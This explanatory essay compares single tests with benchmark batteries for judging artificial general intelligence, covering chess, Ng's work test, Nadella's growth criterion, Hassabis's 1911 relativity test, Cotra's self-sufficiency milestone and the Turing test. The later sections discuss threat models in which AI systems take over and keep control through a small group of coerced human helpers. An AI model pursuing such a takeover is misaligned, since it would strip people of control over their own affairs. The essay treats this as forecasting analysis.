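# Single tests and benchmark batteries for artificial general intelligence: which is harder to redefine?

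## What does it mean to redefine a test for general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with roughly the breadth of human cognitive ability. A single AGI system could, for example, draft a contract, pick up an unfamiliar card game and plan a family's holiday. People agree on little beyond that. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other definitions are based on the range of an educated adult's abilities, or on how efficiently a system learns something new. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who thinks there is no such thing as general intelligence, in machines or in people.

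Deciding whether a system is AGI therefore requires a test. In AI research, this is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, such as several hundred bar-exam questions with an answer key. The threshold is the score that counts as a pass. Some people would use a single criterion, meaning one test or observable outcome that decides the whole matter. The oldest example is the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by text alone. Another is the coffee test, which many people credit to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Under this test, AGI arrives when a machine can enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Others prefer a battery, which is a set of tests with an aggregation rule, the formula or condition that turns many scores into one verdict. A very simple aggregation rule would be that a system must pass at least eight of ten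 tests.

Redefining a test means changing what counts as success after seeing the results. Critics mostly complain about raised standards, but lowering them is redefinition too, and both matter when judging the September 2026 claims that AGI has arrived.

### Tests that define and tests that indicate

By one common convention, a body temperature above 38 °C defines fever, but it only indicates infection. A doctor who learns that a new drug caused a patient's fever will stop suspecting an infection without redefining the word "infection".

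A defining test determines by stipulation whether a system is AGI, while an indicating test provides evidence about AGI, which its users define in some other way. The extreme form of the defining view is operationism, the physicist Percy Bridgman's doctrine (1927) that a concept means nothing more than the operations by which people measure it. Bridgman concluded that, strictly speaking, two sets of operations give two concepts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) explains. On this view, replacing the test also replaces the concept of AGI. Most philosophers now reject the doctrine.

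People who propose tests seldom say whether passing would define general intelligence or only indicate it. The coffee test reads like a definition, but it appeals because making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen takes many abilities at once, which is a reason to treat it as evidence. The difference starts to matter once a machine passes. If the test was a definition, the proposer can accept the result or give up the definition. A proposer who meant the test as evidence can also keep the definition and decide that the evidence was weaker than it looked. Sometimes that is the right conclusion, but it is also convenient for someone who dislikes the result.

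### Four ways to change a verdict

The most direct way to redefine a test is to replace it with a new one. The new test may be harder, as when a machine wins one game and is then set a more difficult one, but it may also be easier. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks when robots went on struggling to handle objects. The definitions narrowed to cognitive tasks, which left out greasing a car, and later to whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

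*Reinterpretation* changes how a test is read without changing its wording, which can make the test harder or easier to pass. For example, "most economically valuable work" can be read as including plumbing or excluding it. A less obvious case concerns the reference class, the people with whom testers compare a system. Claims about AGI often invoke the "well-educated adult", and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) shows that the phrase supports opposite verdicts on the same systems. If it means doing better than such an adult on many separate tasks, the AI systems of 2024 and 2025 could pass. If it means matching the adult across the whole range of abilities, they failed, chiefly because of poor long-term memory.

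Testers can also keep the test and its wording but *change the conditions*, such as the time limit, the number of attempts or the tools allowed. For current systems, the harness, which is the software around a model, sets many of these conditions, including what the model can remember and which tools it can use. A model that fails a memory test may pass the same test when given a file for notes. Aguilera Briones lists memory, tools and prompting among the open questions in adapting human psychological tests to machines.

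The last way is *discounting*, which means accepting the result but denying that it shows what people took it to show. Mitchell discounts high marks in exams such as the SAT or the bar exam, because a machine can't necessarily do what a person with the same mark can. Failures can be discounted too. Aguilera Briones imagines someone who claims that AGI has arrived and concedes that a system lacks an adult's long-term memory, but replies that this hardly matters if the system already does most of the adult's paid work.

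### Chess

Before anyone spoke of AGI, researchers in the 1950s asked what a good chess machine would reveal about thinking. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, noted in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that most people believed skilful chess required thinking. A machine that played well, he wrote, would therefore force them either to admit that thinking can be mechanised or to restrict the concept of thinking further. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who were building their own chess program, made a bolder claim in 1958. They wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavour.

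In the 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might well say that it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. An indicating test needs a premise like this one, that only a generally intelligent system can pass.

IBM's Deep Blue, which could evaluate 200 million chess positions a second, lost a match to the world champion Garry Kasparov in February 1996. It won the rematch 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997, which made it, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*, the first computer "to defeat a reigning world champion under standard tournament time controls". Beating the world champion held up well as a criterion for chess. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin set up a $100,000 prize in 1980 for the first program to do so in a regulation match, and Deep Blue's builders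 collected it in the summer of 1997 (Peterson, 1997, *Silicon Champions of the Game*).

Chess was already losing its standing as a criterion for intelligence before Kasparov lost. In a New York Times article after the 1996 match, which The Spokesman-Review ran as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, the philosopher John Searle called chess mathematically trivial and compared the machine to a pocket calculator. Hofstadter had also changed his mind, saying, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." This is Shannon's second option, narrowing the concept of thinking, and a plain case of reinterpretation. The forecaster Paul Saffo asked what the "new arbitrary measure" would be and suggested the board game Go, or filling in a tax form without provoking an audit. Simon, however, still said that what Deep Blue did was thinking.

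After Kasparov's defeat, researchers also proposed different games and different conditions, which are the other ways to change a test's verdict. The contents list of *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997), from a workshop on the match held by AAAI, the main American AI society, includes a paper titled "Chess Isn't Tough Enough", whose subtitle refers to better games. In *AI as Sport*, John McCarthy (1997), one of the founders of AI research, argued that tournaments should admit only programs with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second per move on a standard machine. His motive was scientific. He thought chess could have served AI as the fruit fly served genetics, but that the field had bred racing flies instead. Still, a champion that has to win again under tighter limits faces a higher bar, whatever the motive for setting it.

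Most of the argument was about discounting, and the reasons varied considerably in quality. Many commentators said that Deep Blue merely searched "blindly" through millions of moves. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) thought this was a fallacy, because any real explanation of intelligence will break it down into small steps that are not themselves intelligent. The firing of single neurons looks just as blind. The premise that Deep Blue relied on brute force alone was also doubtful. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), Simon and Munakata pointed out that Deep Blue had doubled its speed between the two matches. With four or five continuations to consider at each half-move, this let it look only about 0.46 of a half-move further ahead (log 2 / log 4.5). They credited most of the improvement to chess knowledge. Yet even they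 placed grandmaster chess towards the upper end of the "moderately difficult" tasks, although Simon had once put it near the core of the intellect.

McDermott gave another reason for denying that Deep Blue was intelligent, which was its narrowness. It could not recognise or pick up a chess piece, or discuss the game it had just won. This is a much better reason because it depends on what the machine can do, not on whether anyone understands how it works.

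The general pattern is called the *AI effect*, the tendency to stop regarding an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. In his 1979 book, Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the best-known formulation, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. The effect may also have contributed to the idea of AGI. The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term in 1997, the year of Kasparov's rematch with Deep Blue, and Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* attributes the term's later success to the wish for a standard that covered many domains, which no chess machine could meet.

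There is a good reply to the charge of bad faith, however: chess was a proxy, and people may rightly drop a proxy that turns out to be easier than they expected. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who returned to Hofstadter's forecast after the 1996 match, judged that events had thoroughly disproved it. Deep Blue played superbly and could not have said what checkmate is, noted Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. The point is easy to put in terms of probability. How strongly a pass supports the conclusion that a system is generally intelligent depends on the ratio

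P(pass | generally intelligent) / P(pass | not generally intelligent).

Hofstadter's forecast in effect put the lower term close to zero, so that a pass would have been nearly conclusive. Then a machine without general intelligence reached champion level at chess. This raised the lower term and brought the ratio closer to one, so a win at chess is now almost no evidence of general intelligence, even though the definition of general intelligence hasn't changed. But the reply needs independent evidence that the system which passed is narrow. Someone who infers the narrowness from the pass itself ("a machine did it, so it can't have needed intelligence") is repeating the AI effect.

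### When is a revision fair?

A fair correction and an evasion can look the same from outside, so it helps to ask how someone changed the test as well as what they changed. Aguilera Briones proposes judging a change by its procedure. Whoever runs the test must fix the threshold before the results come in, record every change, and apply each change only to later results. Older results must also remain interpretable after the revision. It doesn't matter whether the threshold goes up or down, or who moves it. Aguilera Briones would audit the reviser's authority and interests separately, because a company with a financial stake in the verdict could still follow the procedure perfectly.

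The makers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, publicly explained their move to a harder second version, numbered it and applied it only from then on. Aguilera Briones still gives the benchmark only a middling mark for stability, because scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. These marks are one person's judgement, as no second rater has applied the scheme, and Aguilera Briones does not present it as validated.

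The Fredkin Prize easily meets the main conditions, because its terms stood for seventeen years and the donor's money went to the first team to satisfy them. The larger claim about chess and intelligence is harder to judge, because nobody had written down a threshold for it. Critics who say that the standard changed in 1997 are assuming that there was one. Shannon had warned that the concept of thinking might be narrowed, but he gave no rule for choosing between narrowing it and accepting that machines can think.

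The requirement that changes apply only to later results suits a defining test, where people may have signed contracts or placed bets based on the old rule, but it suits an indicating test much less well. A laboratory that finds a fault in its thermometer also corrects last month's readings. Similarly, if a win at chess is poor evidence of general intelligence, it was already poor evidence when Deep Blue won. Aguilera Briones designed the procedure for public verdicts, where it fits best. People who offer a test only as evidence can still do something similar by stating in advance what discovery would make them abandon it. Hofstadter came close to this in 1979 by making a forecast that a champion program confined to chess was enough to refute.

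## Why would anyone prefer a single criterion?

The Fredkin Prize for computer chess shows the appeal of a single criterion. Its terms fitted into one sentence and never changed, and anyone who followed the match could see who had won. People who want something similar for AGI have four main reasons. A single criterion has fewer parts to alter than a battery, and outsiders can check it. Its backers can commit to it publicly before there are any results. It can also be defined as the outcome they care about, whereas chess was only a proxy.

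A single criterion has fewer parts to change than a battery. A battery of ten tests has ten sets of tasks, ten thresholds and an aggregation rule, so someone who dislikes the verdict has twenty-one things to adjust. A single criterion has one task and one threshold, and people tend to notice when either changes. But the whole verdict depends on each of those two parts. If a system must pass eight of ten tests, making one test harder can overturn a pass only if the system passed exactly eight, including that one. Raising the threshold of a single criterion can overturn any narrow pass. Counting parts also leaves out the choices made in interpreting them. "As well as a skilled human" is a single threshold, but somebody still has to choose the human, the measure and the number of attempts.

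Whether outsiders can check a criterion depends mostly on what it measures. Anyone can verify a checkmate or look up national growth figures, but a test that only the owner of a large data centre can run is no more open than a benchmark scored in private. The backers of a battery can also commit to it by publishing everything beforehand. A single sentence has the advantage of being easier to remember, so people may catch anyone who later misquotes it, provided the proposer keeps using the same sentence.

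The most interesting of the four arguments is about outcomes, and Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster at the evaluation organisation METR, makes it in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She writes that phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" make people's eyes glaze over, and that different readers interpret them very differently. She would rather describe in detail the consequences that made an ability worth forecasting. If the criterion is the outcome itself, nobody can discount a pass as critics discounted Deep Blue's win. But outcomes depend on much besides what a machine can do. Five proposals, all with fairly definite wording, show how much of the case for a single criterion holds up.

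### Doing people's jobs

In a 2005 article titled *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, the Stanford computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed the employment test as a replacement for the Turing test. To pass, AI programs must do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. Nilsson would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

Employers are the obvious judges, since they already decide whether work is acceptable and lose money when they decide badly. But Nilsson required only that machines *could* do the jobs, so a job counts even where law, custom or cost keeps a person in it, and an employer who has never tried a machine can't say whether it could do the work. Nilsson also hoped for general-purpose systems that people could teach much as they teach new staff, yet the fraction of jobs would be the same if thousands of specialised machines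 each did one job.

The list of jobs causes more trouble, because it changes as machines improve. Suppose that people worked in 1,000 occupations in 2005, that machines then took over 400 of them entirely, and that people moved into 100 new ones which machines can't do. Machines can now do 40% of the occupations on the 2005 list, but none of the 700 that people still hold. Updating the list is therefore enough to change the result, even if nobody redefines the test. Fixing the list in advance would solve the problem, but it would turn the employment test into a battery of hundreds of separate tests with a rule for combining them.

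The required fraction of jobs also determines when machines would pass the test. They might be able to do half of all jobs decades before they can do the last few, and anyone who insisted on actual employment would also have to wait for employers to adopt the machines.

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (January 2026), Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" in which a judge chooses the work instead of taking it from a list. The test subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and Zoom. The judge designs a task lasting several days, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. Neither the machine nor the human knows in advance what the work will be, so developers can't tune their systems to it. The machine passes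 if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

This is the quickest of the five proposals, with a verdict in days. It also leaves the most to the judge, and Ng doesn't specify who that is or how many different jobs a system must do. The number of jobs greatly affects the chance of passing. Suppose a system can match skilled professionals in 80% of remote jobs. If the judge picks one job at random, the system has an 80% chance of passing. If it must pass ten such jobs in a row, the chance is 0.8 to the power of ten, or about 11%. A judge who looks for weak spots could lower the chance further. If the judge allows a few failures out of ten, the test has an aggregation rule again.

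Secrecy makes outside checking harder but not impossible. A judge could deposit the task, the number of runs and the pass mark with a third party before the test and publish them afterwards, though each task could then be used only once.

Ng argues that if computers are as intelligent as people, they should be able to do the work of someone a company might hire. On that reasoning, failing the test is strong evidence against a claim of AGI, but passing is weaker evidence for one, because a system built for customer service might handle a call centre and nothing else. This suits the test's purpose, which is to counter exaggerated claims. Ng thinks companies that promise AGI within a few quarters usually have a much lower bar in mind, and that they mislead students choosing a subject and executives choosing investments. Ng adds that it would be "a good thing" if every system failed, since this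 would reduce the risk of an investment bubble. That may well be right, but someone who hopes for a particular result should probably not judge the test.

### Ten per cent growth

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, prefers a criterion that needs no judge of AI at all. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025, he dismissed companies' own announcements of AGI as benchmark hacking, and said that the real benchmark was the world economy growing at 10% a year. (Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI reportedly relied on a different figure, $100 billion in profits.)

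The case for a single criterion looks strong when that criterion is economic growth. National statistical offices would measure it, and they have no stake in whether AGI has arrived. Developers can't tune a model to the growth rate. The effect would also be too large to miss. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years, while growth of 10% would double it in a little over seven.

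The wording is looser than it sounds, though. In the same answer, Nadella also mentioned 7%, and 5% after inflation for developed countries. The developed economies together grew by more than 5% in 2021 because they were recovering from the pandemic. China's economy grew by about 10% a year for three decades with hardly any contribution from AI. So the criterion needs a minimum duration, a fixed set of countries and some way of separating growth due to AI from other growth, which economists could argue about for a long time.

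Errors in the other direction are just as likely. A laboratory might build a system with every human cognitive ability and keep it for internal research, or governments might restrict its use, and growth would barely change. Conversely, a large collection of narrow tools might raise growth to 10% without any of them being general. Nadella's criterion is best read as a test of whether AI has transformed the economy. For AGI, it is only an indicator, and a late one. Statistical offices revise their figures for years, and ruling out a temporary rebound would take several years of fast growth, by which time the change would be obvious without the statistics.

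### Rediscovering relativity

Philip Ball's 2026 feature in *Nature* describes a test of scientific discovery proposed by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The idea is to train a language model only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it can come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. Several teams have since built models from old texts. In *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a summary of the feature for a Chinese newspaper, Zhang (2026) writes that, judging by their results, AI is still a considerable distance from breakthroughs like Einstein's.

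Hassabis defined AGI separately from the test he proposed for it. In IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), the transcript of an event at the Indian Institute of Science on 17 February, he defined AGI as "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities that humans can", and said that this definition had never changed. He then listed what current systems lacked, including true creativity, continual learning and long-term planning, before suggesting the 1911 test as "a true test of whether we have a full AGI system". The test therefore depends on a premise like Hofstadter's about chess, that nothing short of general intelligence could pass. The premise is more plausible for this test than for chess, but it isn't obvious. A system might find the equations of general relativity and still be very bad at planning a family holiday. In the same answer, Hassabis complained about "jagged" systems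 that win gold medals at the mathematics olympiad and then fail at simple problems.

The details also vary between tellings. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) has the 1911 cut-off too, but places the remark at that week's AI summit in New Delhi. *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026), on the Chinese business site Huxiu, attributes to Hassabis a version with a cut-off of 1901 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity as the target. In another interview, Hassabis gave no year and asked whether a system could have come up with relativity from the information Einstein had.

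These are quite different tests. Special relativity deals with space, time and motion but leaves out gravity, and its mathematics is much simpler, but a model with a 1901 cut-off would have to find the central idea by itself. A model with a 1911 cut-off could read special relativity, Einstein's first argument that gravity and acceleration are equivalent (1907) and Hermann Minkowski's geometry of space-time (1908), so it would be finishing a programme that Einstein had already begun in print. Even "1911" is ambiguous, because Einstein submitted a paper in June of that year arguing that gravity bends light, and whether the model could read it would depend on the month of the cut-off. Hassabis was answering questions on a stage and said "say 1911", so none of this suggests bad faith, but it shows that one memorable criterion can drift without anyone deciding to change it.

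Physicists would presumably judge the result, with the unusual advantage of already knowing the right answer. But that answer was not the only reasonable one in 1915. In 1912 and 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a rival theory of gravity that was consistent with special relativity, and observations of starlight bending near the Sun did not count decisively against it until 1919. Marcela Carena, who directs Canada's Perimeter Institute for theoretical physics, says in Chang (2026), *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен*, the Russian version of a New York Times report, that a theory can be perfectly consistent and still not be the one that describes nature. A model that produced Nordström's theory would therefore fail the Einstein test despite having done first-rate physics.

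Judges who know the answer may also read it into output that doesn't contain it. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. Zhang reports that Hla gave the model observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the thought experiment about a person in a lift that later helped Einstein reach general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it didn't develop the idea. It mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics texts without grasping how the phenomena were related. A reader in 1900 would have had no reason to pick out the remark about pulses from all the others. A fair version of the test would therefore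 have to limit the hints and the number of answers, and require the system to choose its own best theory.

Keeping later information out of old-text models is also difficult. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that they trained on English text from before 1931. They filtered out documents with anachronistic phrases, but misdated books and modern introductions to old ones got through. The model picked up information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and some details of the Second World War. In an Einstein test, a single leaked textbook could let a model pass without discovering anything. Researchers can at least measure the problem. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built a benchmark of 2,344 historical events to test how much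 history their model has learned and whether it has information from after its cut-off.

Levine and colleagues mention Hassabis's question but tested an easier one, whether a model with no knowledge of digital computers could learn to program from a few examples. They did not test the model for relativity, which could have appeared in its training data. Given 100 attempts at each problem, the model solved some, but every correct program was either a single line or a small change to an example. In the best case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

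We can probably learn little about AI in general from these failures, because the models are so small and their training text is so poor. Levine and colleagues had 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of text, and Luo and colleagues had 54 billion, whereas Meta trained its Llama 3 models of 2024 on about 15 trillion. Scanning software also garbles the old books. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that training a model on text from conventional scanning software gave only 30% of the performance that human transcriptions would give with the same computing power. They think they could eventually collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as able as the original ChatGPT, though an earlier cut-off date would leave less text.

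A serious practical objection to the Einstein test is that the most capable systems can't take it, since they have already read about relativity. Someone would have to train a separate system on texts that predate the theory, and there may not be enough of them to train a good one. An AI with every human cognitive ability could then exist for years without anyone being able to give it the test. One could fairly reply that a truly general system should need less text, as Einstein did, but the test would then measure learning efficiency, which is only one part of Hassabis's definition.

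Some people expect language models to fail for a deeper reason. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) distinguishes abduction, which invents a new explanation, from deduction, which draws conclusions from premises, and induction, which generalises from many cases. Einstein had too few observations for induction, and deduction can't supply its own premises. Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, concludes that a language model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but is "structurally incapable" of the jump to the assumptions themselves. The article on Huxiu similarly concludes that a model will look for solutions inside the old framework because it learned what is reasonable from old texts.

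In one experiment that fits this view, Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. According to Zhang, the model produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each system. But the experiment tested only one specialised model, and Mullainathan regards AI's disproof in May 2026 of an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős as genuine conceptual progress. Chang reports that the best AI agent has scored 49 out of 50 on unpublished physics problems that take an expert about a day, and that the experts who set them repeatedly found that the mistakes were their own. Those problems were well short of frontier research, but "structurally incapable" is still a strong conclusion to draw from an argument about how Einstein thought.

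### Machines that need no people

Cotra tries to avoid the term AGI, which she says "practically begs to be watered down". In January 2026 she disagreed with the policy writer Dean Ball's recent claim that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, but she did not find the fight very interesting. In Planned Obsolescence she proposed another milestone, "hopefully more concrete and less debatable", called a completely self-sufficient AI population. It consists of AI systems and the chips, power stations, factories and robots that sustain them. To meet the criterion, these systems must be able to keep multiplying without limit even if everyone on Earth died at once.

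The criterion fits in one short sentence, but it requires so much that machines could not meet it just by preparing for a test. To keep running, they would have to repair and eventually replace their own power supply and buildings. To multiply, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build somewhere to put them. Later they would have to find substitutes for materials that ran out, and perhaps prepare for geomagnetic storms.

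Self-sufficiency is not the same as intelligence, since bacteria reproduce without human help and nobody thinks they are generally intelligent. Cotra would presumably reply that machines built on anything like today's hardware would need a very broad range of abilities to sustain themselves, and that she is proposing a replacement for AGI anyway. She is professionally interested in whether AI could take over the world. Self-sufficiency bears directly on the danger she wants to forecast, because AI systems that killed every human before they could sustain themselves would also destroy themselves. Of the five, hers is the clearest example of naming the outcome, or something very close to it.

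The criterion is hard to judge because nobody can run the test. It concerns what would happen if everyone died, so a judge would have to trace every input to the AI industry and ask whether any still requires a person. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with Cotra and Lee in the magazine *Asterisk*, the interviewer, Clara Collier, doubted that anyone could separate the supply of chips and energy for AI from the rest of the economy. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over most of the physical work, but she also wants someone to map the whole chain and count the people it needs. She guesses that the current AI population depends on tens of millions of people.

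Cotra concedes in Planned Obsolescence that there will probably be an ambiguous period when AIs do most of the research and many robots are at work, but people still do odd tasks and no one knows how replaceable those people are. That is a considerable concession for a milestone meant to be less debatable. Her defence has to be that the ambiguity is temporary and factual. People could reduce it by investigating the supply chain, which would not help settle a disagreement over what "most economically valuable work" means.

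She also accepts that the criterion depends on deployment. If AI could run every power station but people still ran them, the AI population would not be self-sufficient. Cotra calls this "a feature rather than a bug". She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate as fast as they can, so that adoption would lag behind ability by no more than a couple of years. If someone expects a much longer lag, she wants the forecast to expose that disagreement. This defence works for forecasting, but anyone using the criterion to judge what AI *can* do would get the wrong answer until adoption caught up, and people disagree about how long that would take.

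Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, expects a very long lag. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra thinks a self-sufficient population is more likely than not within ten years. In Cotra and Lee, Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens. His reasons come mostly from watching robots. Six years earlier, he had written that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. The company that makes them has grown a lot, but they still aren't everywhere. He thinks that once a humanoid robot with all the relevant human characteristics works, it would need another ten to twenty years to become cheap, reliable and numerous. He also doubts that machines would have the unwritten knowledge of people such as the Taiwanese workers who know which settings keep a particular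 chip-making machine running.

Cotra replied that robots are probably held back mainly by their brains, not their bodies. Companies would train AI on that unwritten knowledge because it is profitable, and more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error. She also thinks that very intelligent systems might bypass robots with some biologically inspired technology. Lee was not persuaded about the timing.

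The disagreement between Cotra and Lee mostly supports the case for a single criterion. Their forecasts are decades apart, yet they are clearly forecasting the same thing, and they largely agree on what to watch, such as the number, cost and reliability of humanoid robots. People who argue about whether AGI has arrived often can't agree on either. Cotra and Lee did have to clear up some wording, though. Lee began by saying that suitable humanoid robots don't exist, and Cotra pointed out that factories are already making thousands of humanoids. They turned out to disagree about whether today's models count. They also differ on what would show progress. Cotra would accept automation of any kind, while Lee thinks that specialised machines could do 99% of the work and still leave people indispensable for the last 1%.

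### When certainty comes too late

The proposals that leave the least room for dispute are also slow, because they rely on consequences that appear only after the abilities that produce them. Ten per cent growth over several years would be hard to explain away, and so would a civilisation of machines that no longer needed anyone. Ng's judge could give a verdict within a week, but critics could question the judge immediately.

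Whether lateness matters depends on what people want the verdict for. A historian can wait. A government that intends to act when the criterion is met needs the verdict early enough to leave time for preparation, so

date of verdict + time needed to prepare < date of danger.

Self-sufficiency is a poor warning of danger from AI. AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they could survive human extinction, but a period of ambiguity about whether they were would delay the verdict, and other dangers could arrive sooner. As Cotra notes in Planned Obsolescence, AI systems might take over and keep control while still relying on people for physical work. A government waiting for self-sufficiency would miss such a takeover. Lee is sceptical about robots but agrees that something like it is possible in theory. In Cotra and Lee, he imagines a society in which an AI makes the high-level decisions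 and people wear cameras and earpieces that tell them exactly what to do. He hopes people wouldn't put up with this, but thinks it could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace them.

Cotra writes that "we certainly shouldn't" put off safety measures until a self-sufficient AI population obviously exists, and in Cotra and Lee she calls this "a pretty late milestone". She proposes deriving weaker milestones from it by asking how many people a given AI population still needs and how skilled they must be. The number might fall from a million to 100,000 and then to 1,000. Once it is down to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced or willing helpers could be enough for a takeover. She thinks one or more of these weaker milestones will be more useful to policymakers than full self-sufficiency.

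This fix is sensible, but it gives up some of the criterion's appeal. Someone has to choose the number that triggers action and estimate it from a survey of the world economy. Lee doubts that thousands of people could ever be enough, since a mine in Chile needs someone in Chile to do whatever the robots can't. His figure would be at least in the millions, and possibly in the hundreds of millions.

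The alternative is to keep the late criterion and act on forecasts of when it will be met. People treat many dangers this way, and a clear criterion helps because everyone's probabilities refer to the same event. A government that accepted Cotra's forecast would expect roughly even odds of self-sufficient AI within ten years and would start preparing at once, whereas one that accepted Lee's might reasonably do other things first. Even if both governments accepted the same definition, they could not use it to decide which forecast to believe.

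## What happened when the Turing test was passed?

The Turing test has a longer record than any other single criterion for machine intelligence. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950, programs have taken it in public competitions since 1991, and people announced passes in 2014, 2024 and 2025. Turing left much of the procedure open, so whoever ran the test had to decide how long it should last, who should judge it and what counted as a pass.

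### The imitation game

Turing opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) by asking whether machines can think. He argued that if the answer depended on how people ordinarily use the word "think", an opinion poll could settle it, which he considered absurd. He therefore replaced the question with one about a game. A man and a woman, both out of sight, type answers to an interrogator, who must decide which is which. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

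To pass, a machine must fool interrogators as often as a man does. If interrogators mistake the man for the woman in 30% of games, the machine has to fool them in 30% too. Turing gave no estimate of how well men would do. Later in the paper he had a man play the machine's opponent, so it isn't clear whether the machine should imitate a woman or simply a human being.

The conversation is typed, so the judge can't see or hear the participants, and the questions can cover almost any subject. Turing's sample questions involved a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. He answered the objection that a machine might only parrot its answers by pointing out that oral examiners already deal with this problem. He imagined an examiner asking the writer of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would not do as well as "a summer's day", then trying "a winter's day", and pressing further with each reply. If a machine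 kept answering such questions well, he thought, even a sceptic would hesitate to call it an easy contrivance. His argument depends on the judge being free to ask anything and follow up on the answers.

Turing accepted that a machine might think in its own way and still play the imitation game badly, so failure proves little. He gave figures only in a forecast, and he did not say that meeting them would count as a pass. He believed that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning.

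In a BBC discussion two years later, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, Turing replaced the single interrogator with a jury. To pass, a machine had to fool a "considerable proportion" of the jurors, who should not be experts on machines. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot notes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that Turing told listeners he did not want to define thinking. Turing also said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred.

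### The Loebner Prize

The first public Turing test contest used an easier version of the test. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, established the prize, and a committee under the philosopher Daniel Dennett held the first round at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991. Shieber (1994), who was a referee, recalls in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that the committee believed no program had the slightest chance in an open conversation. The rules therefore limited each program and each human to one declared topic and barred the judges from "trickery or guile". The ten judges were members of the public without special expertise in computing. Equipment trouble reduced the number of human participants from the planned four to two and shortened each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven.

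Five of the ten judges mistook the winning program for a human. Its topic was "whimsical conversation", so it could talk nonsense and still be on topic. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, for a computer, at least one of them because they thought no human would know so much.

The result led to three of the four kinds of redefinition described earlier. Shieber *discounted* it because people are easily fooled and the program's author had found a loophole in the rules, though Shieber thought such an elegant dodge deserved to win. Loebner *replaced* the grand prize task with a harder one that also involved sound and images, in response to critics who found the test shallow. A silver medal remained for text alone, according to Powers in *The Total Turing Test and the Loebner Prize* (1998). The organisers also *changed the conditions* by making half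 of the judges AI experts. A program conversing in text had to fool half the judges, according to the International Herald Tribune (2001).

The conditions sometimes got easier as well as harder. Judges had over 20 minutes for each pair of contestants from 2004, five minutes in 2008 and 2009, and then 25. The same program could have done better or worse from year to year because of the change in time. The University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* records that the judges in 2011 were two AI academics and two journalists, and that no program fooled any of them. A program called Eugene Goostman missed that final after coming eighth out of nine in the audience vote that chose the finalists.

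### Eugene Goostman

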